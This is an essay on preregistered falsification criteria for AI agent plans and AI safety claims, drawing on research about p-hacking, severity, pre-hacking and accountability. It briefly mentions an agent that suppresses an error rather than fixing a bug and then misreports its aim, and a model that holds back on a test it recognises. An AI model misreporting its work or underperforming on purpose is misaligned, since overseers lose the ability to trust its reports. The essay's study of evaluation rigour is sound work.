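# Preregistered falsification criteria for AI agent actions and safety claims

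## Falsification criteria and what fixing them in advance is meant to prevent

A falsification criterion is a statement of which observation would show that a claim or plan is wrong. For instance, a company that sells a blood-pressure pill might say it will stop claiming that the pill works if patients who take it for twelve weeks do no better than patients on a placebo. The timing of such a statement matters, so scientists who want others to hold them to a prediction write it down before they have the results. In preregistration, the formal version of this practice, they record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated, unalterable document before anyone knows the results.

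Medicine and psychology have used preregistration for years. In artificial intelligence, it could apply to an AI agent's planned actions and to a developer's claims about the safety of its product. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its plan is the text, produced before or between steps, that sets out the coming actions and their expected results. Agents have begun to negotiate contracts, manage portfolios and moderate platforms (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*), so a bad plan can cost somebody money.

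A safety claim is a statement that an AI system does not pose a given risk, or poses it only below a stated level. More elaborate claims take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a customer-service agent might include the claim that the agent cannot refund more than fifty dollars, supported by its permission settings and a thousand test conversations in which people tried to trick it. If a customer then talks the agent into refunding five hundred, that event is a defeater, which is information that undermines a step in the argument.

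### The six parts of a criterion

Suppose an AI company promises, "We will stop if the model seems dangerous." This resembles a falsification criterion, but it would be very hard to break because it doesn't specify what evidence to examine, how bad the results would have to be, or who decides. "Stop" might mean cancelling the model or delaying it by a week. Whatever happens, the company can say afterwards that the model did not seem dangerous.

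A criterion that an outsider could apply has six parts. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What would turn out to be wrong | The model cannot break into a defended company network without human help |
| Observation | What somebody will look at | Twenty attempts by the model on a specified test network, 48 hours each |
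| Threshold | Which result counts as failure | Two or more complete break-ins |
| Date | When the result is due | 1 March, and in any case before customers get access |
| Judge | Who decides | A named outside testing firm with access to the full logs |
| Consequence | What follows from failure | No release until the company adds safeguards and the firm repeats the test |

Leaving out any one part makes it easier for the company to avoid a failing result. It can dismiss one break-in in twenty as a fluke if there is no threshold, or keep preparing the test until after the release if there is no date. The threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive results. For example, if the test network crashes after three attempts, zero break-ins should count as inconclusive and not as a pass.

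Criteria that a third party can apply are harder to write than they look. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who experiment on language models commit to testing a model that does not exist yet. Their plan therefore has to describe the future model closely enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies. The paper recommends setting conditions such as a price per token (the unit of text by which providers charge), a minimum benchmark score or a maximum rate of invalid outputs, along with a rule for what to do when a new family of models appears.

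Scientists can often omit the sixth part because losing the claim is usually enough of a consequence when a prediction fails. A product launch or an agent's task continues unless somebody stops it, so the criterion for either has to specify who stops what.

A criterion for an agent's plan can be quite short. Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new server. Before the copying starts, the plan could state that a script outside the agent's control will count the rows in both tables before anything is deleted, and that if the counts differ, the copy has failed, the old table stays and the user gets a message. This criterion has all six parts, which makes it checkable, but it may still check the wrong thing, since the row counts would match even if the copying had garbled every address.

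### Preregistration, pre-analysis plans and registered reports

People use these terms loosely, and the differences affect how much a commitment rules out. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues) describes preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis before knowing the outcomes, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry that preserves it. In practice, registrations vary a lot in detail, and some give a hypothesis and a sample size but leave the analysis open.

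A pre-analysis plan fills that gap by specifying which participants the researchers will exclude, which statistical test they will run, and which outcome is the primary one. Not every registration contains such a plan, so readers can't assume that a preregistered study fixed these choices in advance.

In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and the editors may then accept the article in principle. This commits them to publishing it whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan and the study meets basic quality standards. The editors' commitment, which ordinary preregistration lacks, removes much of the researchers' motive to hunt for a positive result. The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013.

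None of these arrangements forbids changes. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher, Jolene, who registers a study of 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep during the experiment. Her plan has no rule for excluding sleeping babies, so if she leaves them out of the analysis, that is a deviation, meaning a difference between the registered plan and what she did. If her article does not mention the deviation, it is undisclosed.

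### What early commitment is supposed to prevent

Fixing falsification criteria in advance is meant to prevent post hoc rationalization, which is building a justification after the outcome is known and presenting it as if it had guided the decision. Suppose a manager sends out a software update on a Friday because a client is impatient. Nothing breaks, and the manager reports having chosen Friday for its light traffic. Similarly, an AI agent that was supposed to fix a bug but only suppressed the error message may write a summary that presents tidying up the error messages as the aim all along.

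This need not involve lying, at least in people. Nosek and colleagues attribute much of it to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Researchers can misremember why they ran a study and sincerely believe they predicted what they found, so a written record is useful to honest researchers too.

Research has three more specific versions of the fault. The best known is p-hacking. In many fields a result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines p-hacking broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. For example, a researcher might get 0.08, drop two unusual participants, get 0.04 and report only the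 second result. The 5 percent rate applies to a single test chosen beforehand, and each further attempt adds another chance of a false alarm.

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if the researcher had held it before. Reito, Christensen and Overgaard (2026), in *HARKing, transparency, and honesty in reporting*, worry about it in orthopedics, where national registries hold thousands of variables. A surgeon could search such a registry, find that one implant does badly in smokers, and write an article that opens with a theory of smoking and implants. Reito and colleagues object only if the surgeon hides that the idea came from the data. Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish HARKing from p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps the original hypothesis and changes the analysis until the results support it, though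 the border between the two is blurred.

Outcome switching is the practice of changing what a trial measures after it has begun. The protocol for a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers named eight outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. It looked effective only on four measures that the investigators added after a first look at the data. They had also tried fifteen other new measures, none of which favoured the drug. Without the protocol, a reader who saw only the four favourable results would have had no reason to suspect the switch.

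### From Popper to experiments on AI

The philosophical argument for early criteria comes from Karl Popper. In *Science*, a chapter that began as a 1953 lecture, Popper (1962) recalls his unease in the Vienna of 1919 with theories that seemed able to explain everything. He once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He meant that each earlier case might have been no sounder than this one, since Adler had read the theory into all of them.

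Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory, which implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If photographs had shown no such shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, and he added in a footnote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". In his account, astrologers escape refutation by keeping their forecasts vague. A promise to stop if a model "seems dangerous" has the same weakness.

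Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, accepted part of this. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) attributed to Popper the idea that intellectual honesty means specifying precisely the conditions under which you would give up your position. But he denied that any single experiment can overturn a scientific theory. He thought a theory is overturned only when a better one replaces it. This objection applies more to theories than to plans. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a rule for that decision, and the rule can be sensible even if the test leaves the underlying science unsettled.

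Medicine formalized early commitment, though at first for a different purpose. A 1997 law required the US government to set up a public registry of certain clinical trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000. The National Library of Medicine's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000) counted over 4,000 studies and described the site as a service to patients, their families and health professionals. Journals and the government began penalizing researchers for failing to register only later. According to the registry's chronology, *History, Policies, and Laws*, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring registration as a condition of publication in 2005. A 2007 law extended the duty to more trials, required sponsors to submit summary results for some of them, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day.

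Psychologists had discussed similar ideas for decades. In 1966, David Bakan suggested that researchers should enter one choice about their statistical test in a central registry before collecting data. Little came of it until psychologists began to doubt their field's results. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, for which it had repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported positive results, only 35, or 36 percent, gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The teams would have expected about 89 if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. The average effect was half its original size.

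The replication teams registered their protocols and followed pre-analysis plans, and the project reported every result, so they had little of the freedom that the original researchers had. Selective analysis and selective publication are therefore plausible explanations for the gap. They are not proven, because samples and settings also differed, and the Open Science Collaboration said it could not tell how much those differences contributed. Preregistration still spread quickly, and by Vaccaro's count the Open Science Framework's general-purpose registry now holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

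Vaccaro wants researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents to preregister their studies, because they can easily try many versions of an experiment and report only some of them. This is called specification search, and it usually leaves no trace in the published article. Recruiting and paying human participants limits how many versions a psychologist can try, but another run with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the prompt, the model, the settings and the scoring rule. Asking an agent to commit to a criterion for its own plan, or a developer to commit to one for its own safety claim, would extend this proposal beyond the researchers it was written for.

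### Three questions for the evidence

Committing in advance may change conduct. A researcher who has registered one primary outcome may report that outcome, and a company that has published a threshold may hold back a release. Showing this requires comparing those who committed with similar people, agents or companies that did not. Random assignment is best, because researchers who choose to preregister may already be more careful. Nosek and colleagues, who advocate preregistration, called the case for it theoretically strong but conceded that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that it makes findings more reproducible.

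Preregistration can make changes visible without preventing them. They give the example of a researcher who registers a list of rules for excluding participants and the intention to try them one after another until the p-value falls below 0.05. The registration doesn't prevent this, and the resulting p-value is worthless, but anyone who reads the plan can see why. This visibility is useful only if somebody reads the plan and compares it with the outcome. It may also lead to restraint later, when people learn that others are checking.

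Preregistration is unlikely to help if the criterion is too vague to fail, if nobody compares the plan with the result, or if the criterion's author can rewrite it without giving a reason. In those cases it could even do harm, because readers may take the existence of a plan as a mark of quality and look less closely at the work.

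## Why the timing of a criterion should matter, and the objections

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher tests it at the 5 percent level. She has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding no effect. If she runs a second, independent analysis, the chance that neither gives a false positive is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. With k independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23 percent for five analyses and 64 percent for twenty.

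Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the risk grows more slowly than the formula suggests, but it can still get large. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn in which the analyst could switch between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender or drop one of three conditions. Combining these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5 percent to over 60 percent.

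A reader who knows how many analyses the researcher ran can correct for them. For twenty analyses, requiring a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05 brings the overall false-positive risk back to about 5 percent. But a finished article rarely shows whether a result came from the only analysis or the best of twenty. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, gives the example of a researcher who registers three tests and reports only the one that came out significant. Anyone who checks the registered plan can calculate that the false-positive risk was 14 percent rather than 5.

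### The same arithmetic for a safety test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI system is safe, and that an unsafe system passes any given criterion 10 percent of the time while a safe one passes 95 percent of the time. A safe system is therefore 9.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass favours safety. An evaluator who initially thought safe and unsafe were equally likely should be about 90 percent confident after a pass that the system is safe.

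If the evaluator may instead try five independent criteria and report the best result, an unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so it passes at least one 41 percent of the time. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least one. The ratio falls to about 2.4, and the same reader should be only 71 percent confident that the system is safe, although the announcement ("the system passed our safety test") could be identical.

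| Rule for declaring a pass | Unsafe system passes | Safe system passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, fixed in advance | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Best of five | 41% | almost 100% | 2.4 |
| Best of twenty | 88% | almost 100% | 1.1 |
| All five required | 0.001% | 77% | about 77,000 |

Running five tests does no harm if the system has to pass them all, as the bottom row shows, but choosing which results to report can mislead readers. Suppose the system passed one criterion and failed four. A reader who hears only about the pass will take it as evidence of 9.5 to 1 in favour of safety, when the five results together support the opposite conclusion, because an unsafe system is about 11,000 times as likely as a safe one to produce them.

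These ratios hold only if the criteria are independent, which real ones never quite are. If all five criteria measured the same thing, the evaluator would have no real choice, and the unsafe system's chance of passing would stay at 10 percent. An evaluator would also have to estimate that 10 percent, which can take a great many trials. But whatever the exact numbers, a pass is weaker evidence when the evaluator has more freedom to choose among results that could differ.

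### Severity

Choosing the criterion afterwards makes a test less severe, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense of the term. As Rubin summarizes Mayo's account, a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. In the example above, the false claim "this system is safe" has a 90 percent chance of failing the single fixed criterion but only a 59 percent chance of failing when the evaluator picks the best of five.

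The result alone doesn't show how severe a test was, because severity also depends on what other results the tester would have accepted as a pass. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who bases his defence of preregistration on Mayo's idea, argues that preregistration lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving the prediction wrong. This is a modest claim, since a registered test can still be a bad one. For example, if a company registers a plan to ask its model whether it is dangerous and release it if it answers no, everybody can see beforehand that the test is nearly worthless.

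Rubin has two objections to this defence. One is that it doesn't fit Popper, whom people often cite in support of preregistration. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability on background knowledge alone. For example, if an observation has a 90 percent chance if the hypothesis is true and a 10 percent chance on background knowledge alone, the severity is 9. That number stays the same even if the researcher secretly tried nineteen other predictions first. Popper relied on the "friendly-hostile cooperation" of rival scientists to catch biased work.

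Rubin is right about the formula, but the arrangement works only if the rivals can run their own tests. Outsiders often can't test an AI model that its developer hasn't released. They have to rely more on the developer's tests, so they have more reason to ask how the developer chose them.

Rubin's other objection is that a plan open to sensible deviations makes severity no more transparent than having no plan. Suppose a researcher registers an ordinary t-test, which compares two averages, and then finds that the scores in one group are much more spread out than in the other. She switches to Welch's t-test, which handles unequal spread better. The change is sensible, but with different data she would have made different changes, and nobody can list them all. The number of possible tests is then unknown, and so is the false-positive rate.

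That conclusion seems too strong. The exact error rate is unknown either way, but a reader who learns of the switch can run both t-tests and see whether they agree. Without a plan, the reader wouldn't know there was anything to compare. Researchers can also settle many of these choices early. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree, with rules such as which test to use if the data don't follow a bell curve. They also suggest scrambling part of the dataset so that analysts can look for such problems without seeing the results.

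### One analysis and no bad intent

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same trouble can arise when a researcher or evaluator runs a single analysis in good faith, without knowingly trying several. The researcher looks at the data, makes a series of reasonable choices and runs one test. With different data, she would have made different but equally reasonable choices and run a different test. Each choice feels like the only possible one because she never sees the other datasets.

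Researchers accused of p-hacking often reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken are willing to believe them, but don't think this makes the p-value valid. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data that chance might have produced, as well as what she did with the data she got.

One of their invented examples is a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths test differ when the questions are about health care or the military. If the effect shows up only in men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if only in women, that women are more sensitive to context. Both explanations fit the original hypothesis, and she might have thought of either only after seeing the data.

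Their real examples include two papers that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, who studied fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy said they had chosen their days beforehand as standard practice in the field. But if their comparison had found no difference, they could have switched to the other paper's days and called that standard practice too.

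People who test AI agents face similar choices. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network that was supposed to be secure. The evaluator reads the log closely, finds that a server restarted halfway through, and discards the run. This may be the right decision, but she probably wouldn't have searched the log for restarts if the agent had failed. A rule fixed in advance, such as discarding every run with a restart, would apply whether the agent succeeded or failed.

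### Whether evidence depends on when someone framed the hypothesis

Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who accepts all this and answers, in effect, "we found what we found", meaning that a paper should report what turned up, whatever anybody expected. They have some sympathy for this answer, but they think anyone who gives it has to stop relying on the p-value and judge how plausible the finding is on other grounds.

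A 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem illustrates the point. Students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance (p = 0.01). If every possible hit rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, this result would make it more than 99 percent probable that the students really could beat chance. But that assumption would be strange, since earlier attempts to demonstrate precognition had a poor record.

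Philosophers have argued about timing since long before p-values existed. They distinguish prediction, in which a theory fits data that played no part in building it, from accommodation, in which the theory was built to fit the data. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that successful predictions carry special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and in 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

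Mill and Keynes had a point, because the date alone can't determine how well evidence supports a hypothesis. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and they still counted it as strong support for his theory, which he had not built to fit the oddity. Data can support a hypothesis even if someone used the data to build it. Colin Howson's example is an urn with an unknown mix of black and white tickets. If you draw a ticket a thousand times, replacing it each time, and 300 draws are black, you have good grounds for saying that about 30 percent of the tickets are black, even though you took that hypothesis from the data.

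A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why prediction still seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin flips with no apparent pattern, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another calls all 99 flips correctly before they happen and also says the next will be heads. Both have made the same statements about the 100 flips, but the second person is the better one to bet with because they evidently have a method that works. On this view, successful prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, in this case a reliable method.

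In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi connects this view to preregistration. Suppose a researcher reports a striking regularity, 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the registered plan called for 35 flips. The plan matters because it reveals that the researcher may have left out whichever 15 flips spoiled the pattern.

The same reasoning answers the Bayesian version of the objection, which is that beliefs should be updated by the likelihood ratio, and the ratio does not include the date on which someone framed the hypothesis. The fall from 9.5 to 2.4 in the safety example came from a Bayesian calculation. The ratio fell because the reader actually learned that an evaluator with five criteria to choose from had found one that the system passed.

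The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* defends preregistration but concedes that a perfectly rational Bayesian robot with complete, unbiased data would not need it. People usually don't have complete data, and they tend to find a hypothesis more plausible after seeing it fit. Publishing every result would provide much of the same benefit as committing in advance, but readers need a way to check that nothing is missing, such as a list that predates the results.

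### Registering a bad idea

Aba Szollosi and six colleagues object that preregistration doesn't fix weak theory, which they regard as psychology's real problem. Their paper circulated as *Preregistration is redundant, at best*, and a later version was titled *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They ask the reader to imagine a random prediction that happens to come true. Nobody would think much of the theory behind it, and registering the prediction beforehand wouldn't improve the theory. They also doubt that writing a plan shows researchers how to theorize better, though it may make them think more.

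The writer at Bayesian Spectacles agrees with most of this and calls preregistration a crutch for statistics, which is itself a crutch for science. But the writer disputes Szollosi and colleagues' further claim that a strong theory dictates which comparisons to make and so leaves no room for p-hacking. The writer challenges them to name one such theory in psychology, and adds that even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, commonly hide the results from themselves while they settle the analysis.

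For safety tests, the objection about weak theory is probably more serious than the statistical ones. A developer who registers a test of twenty attempted break-ins still has to guess how success on a practice network relates to harm outside it. If the guess is wrong, the developer can follow the plan perfectly and learn very little. But committing early lets critics challenge the guess before anyone has a result to defend.

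### Blaming something else for the failure

A theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. When a prediction fails, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, so a defender of the theory can always blame an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

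Blaming an assumption instead of the theory is sometimes correct. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Choi recounts how John Couch Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Johann Gottfried Galle then found that planet, Neptune. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the fault lay with Newton's theory.

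If critics had forced astronomers to drop Newton's theory at its first failed prediction, astronomy would have lost a very good theory. Popper accepted a new assumption that rescued a theory if it could be checked independently. Adams's assumption of an unseen planet met this condition, because anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the planet. Lakatos expected scientists to protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, and he thought this respectable as long as the adjustments led to new predictions that came true.

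A company can use the same move when its model fails a safety test. It might say, perhaps correctly, that the engineers set up the test network badly. A criterion can allow for this excuse without letting it cancel the failure by itself. The plan could require an outside firm to check the network's defences before the test. It could also state that if the company blames the network afterwards, the failure stands until the model passes on a corrected network.

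A pass depends on assumptions too. Concluding from a test that a model can't break into a network assumes that the model was trying, and a model that recognized the test might have held back. Companies have an obvious reason to look for excuses after a failure and much less reason to question a pass, so the plan should say how the evaluator will check the assumptions behind both results.

### Searching before registration

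Maziarz argues that researchers can search for a design likely to give a new result before they register, even if their plan settles every choice and they follow it exactly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". Maziarz's premises are that journals reward results that differ from published ones, and that results often depend on small decisions about design and analysis. In 2012, for example, the researcher Joshua Carp identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-scanning experiment and found that the results varied substantially among them. Research teams therefore have a motive to register whichever reasonable design seems most likely to give them something new.

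A drug trial can favor the drug without any deviation from the registered plan. Some older antihistamines have noticeable side effects, so patients who feel nothing may guess that they are getting the placebo. Researchers can use a sugar pill as the placebo, or a substance that causes a dry mouth, which makes the control group more likely to believe in its treatment and so to report improvement. The sugar pill will therefore tend to make the drug look better, and a team that knows this can register the sugar pill and carry out the trial exactly as promised.

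Maziarz's argument is mainly about whether a whole field's results will agree, and it doesn't show that registration is useless for a single study. If a team tries five analyses on old data, registers the one with the most favorable result and then collects new data, the false-positive rate for that one test returns to 5 percent because the luck in the old data doesn't carry over. Any real bias in the design, such as the choice of placebo, remains.

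AI developers can try out criteria before registering one much more easily than medical researchers can, because they own the system and another run may cost very little. Suppose a developer privately tries five safety criteria, finds one that its model passes and registers that one. If the model passed by luck, a fresh set of trials will probably reveal that. But if it passed because the criterion misses the dangerous ability, it will pass again every time. Readers will treat the result as 9.5 to 1 in favour of safety when, as in the earlier example, it is worth about 2.4 to 1.

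As one alternative, Maziarz suggests running every reasonable version of an analysis and reporting them all, which removes the benefit of picking one. Another approach is to make it impossible to try the test in advance. The proposal to preregister for the next language model does this by having researchers commit before the model exists. When a developer tests its own product, an outside evaluator could choose the criterion and keep the test material private until the day of the test. A timestamp on the developer's own plan isn't enough, because it shows only that the plan is older than the published result, and the developer may already have run the same test privately before writing the plan.

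## Experiments on people who commit to a standard before judging

Researchers have run randomized experiments, mostly on hiring decisions and failing investments, to test whether people judge differently when they fix their criteria early. We can show by arithmetic that a flexible criterion weakens a test, but not how fixing it early affects people's judgment.

### Picking the criteria to fit the candidate

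Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three hiring experiments in 2005 as *Constructed Criteria*. In one, people evaluated applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of credentials. Participants decided that the job required whichever credentials the man had, though they didn't think that the men and women had different strengths. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in the woman's favour.

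Uhlmann and Cohen also had some participants commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and found no discrimination in that group. This is fairly direct evidence that early commitment changes judgments, because the participants did not choose whether to commit early. The result doesn't rule out a small remaining bias.

The people who committed early also didn't know which criteria would favour a man, so the experiment doesn't show whether commitment helps a developer who has already tried out the criteria in private.

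Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported six studies of casuistry, the practice of justifying a biased choice with reasons that sound neutral. The studies covered race and gender bias in hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them appear unbiased to themselves and others. Asking decision makers afterwards whether they applied their standards fairly is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias, because many will sincerely answer yes.

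### Rules for stopping a failing project

A safety criterion is in some ways closer to a stopping rule than to a hiring standard, since it may require a company to give up something it has already paid for. Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing it. Setting a minimum target in advance helped, as did telling people they would have to answer for how they made the decision. Making them answer for how the decision turned out tended to increase escalation.

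The accountability results have not replicated well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. The team kept its materials as close as possible to the originals and found no effect of accountability. It then tried a stronger form of accountability with more participants and again found no effect. Both attempts tested accountability, so they don't show whether minimum targets work.

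Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested stopping rules on senior executives, who are more like the people who make such decisions than students are. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products, and none of the five remedies the researchers tried removed it completely. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did having them commit at launch to a rule they had written themselves. Committing to a ready-made rule worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still.

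This result is awkward for AI companies that write their own safety thresholds, because self-written rules did little to help the executives. One plausible reason is that people who write their own rule can choose one they don't expect to break, or one that leaves them room to argue. A ready-made rule or a new decision maker removes some of that freedom.

Even a rule that comes from somebody else can make people more likely to continue with a product that only just fails it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes car emission valves. Some students played the manager who had launched a new valve, while others took over the product from somebody else. Liang told about half of each group that the valve's market share had to be at least 25 percent. The share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two, so the product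 failed the rule. Of the students with the rule, 73 percent chose to continue, compared with 51 percent of those without it.

Liang repeated the experiment with 129 other students and a minimum of 10 percent. This time Liang added an instruction that the company should end the project if its share was below the minimum. The share fell to 9.5 percent, and 60 percent of the students with the rule continued, against 43 percent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table separates the students by whether they had launched the product.

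| Who decided | Minimum share and result | Continued, with a rule | Continued, without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who launched it | 25%, reached 23.75% | 77% | 67% |
| New person | 25%, reached 23.75% | 69% | 36% |
| Person who launched it | 10%, reached 9.5% | 65% | 60% |
| New person | 10%, reached 9.5% | 56% | 25% |

Most of the harm was among the new decision makers. Without a rule, they were much more willing to stop than the people who had launched the product, but with one they were almost as reluctant. Liang attributes this to the rule becoming a target, since people try harder when a target is close. The explanation may be simpler. A student who learns that 25 percent is acceptable may well think 23.75 percent is nearly fine, while a student who can compare it only with the company's original hopes sees a disappointing product.

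Either way, the threshold was clear, but many students ignored it because they could decide whether to apply it. An AI company that has promised to delay a release after two break-ins in twenty attempts would be in much the same position if exactly two attempts succeeded and its own managers made the final decision. However, Liang did not test results far below the minimum, where a rule might work better, and nobody lost money by continuing.

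It is also unclear how common the underlying bias is. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, people put more into a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with 365 participants, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw's result. A stopping rule would have little to correct in any setting where people don't escalate.

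### Having to justify a judgment to somebody else

A published criterion commits its author and also creates an audience that may later ask for an explanation. Psychologists have studied this second effect separately and call it accountability. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) randomly assigned 325 people to different versions of a task about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or somebody whose views they didn't know.

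Within each of these groups, some participants wrote their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the rest wrote them afterwards. Raters then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A person who wrote that killing is always wrong would get a 1, and one who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing the innocent would get a 3.

Among those who wrote first, people who expected to face a stranger with unknown views averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those with no audience. Among those who had already taken a position, people facing the stranger averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for those with no audience. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that an audience makes people more self-critical while they are still making up their minds, but more defensive once they have committed. Everyone with an audience knew about it from the start, so the difference came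 from whether they had taken a position before they did their thinking.

People who knew what their audience believed could take the easier option of moving their opinions towards the audience's, and they did so if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal answer, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, those expecting a conservative 4.37, and those expecting nobody 4.80. The people who knew their audience's views did not think in much more complex ways than people with no audience.

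Committing made people defensive, but this does not necessarily count against preregistration, because they had committed to an opinion. A preregistered researcher commits to a test and is supposed to accept whatever result it gives. In practice, it is easy to commit to both. A company that announces that its next model is safe and publishes its test criteria on the same day has committed to the answer as well as the test, and its staff may work hard to defend that answer.

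The effect was also small, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and all the averages were near the bottom. Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and the experiment had no right answers against which to check the participants.

A decade later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to work out when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps is what he called "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People have to respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

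An AI company writing a safety report often meets none of these conditions. It usually knows what its investors and critics want to hear, and it has already built the model and may have announced a release date. An outside reviewer who sees the criteria before the tests, and whose opinion the company can't easily guess, would bring the company closer to the conditions Tetlock describes.

Results with working professionals are less encouraging than those with students. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes–* (2000), an INFORMS press release, describes a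 study in which auditors and salespeople distorted new information to favour whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent.

Some of the laboratory findings are shaky too. An earlier experiment suggested that accountability makes people less likely to avoid losses irrationally. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) found no such effect in two experiments, whether people had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome (*Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*). A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before an agency relies on it. The same advice would suit AI companies, since their staff have to consider colleagues, budgets and release dates, while a student judging an invented applicant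 does not.

### Students who preregistered their dissertations

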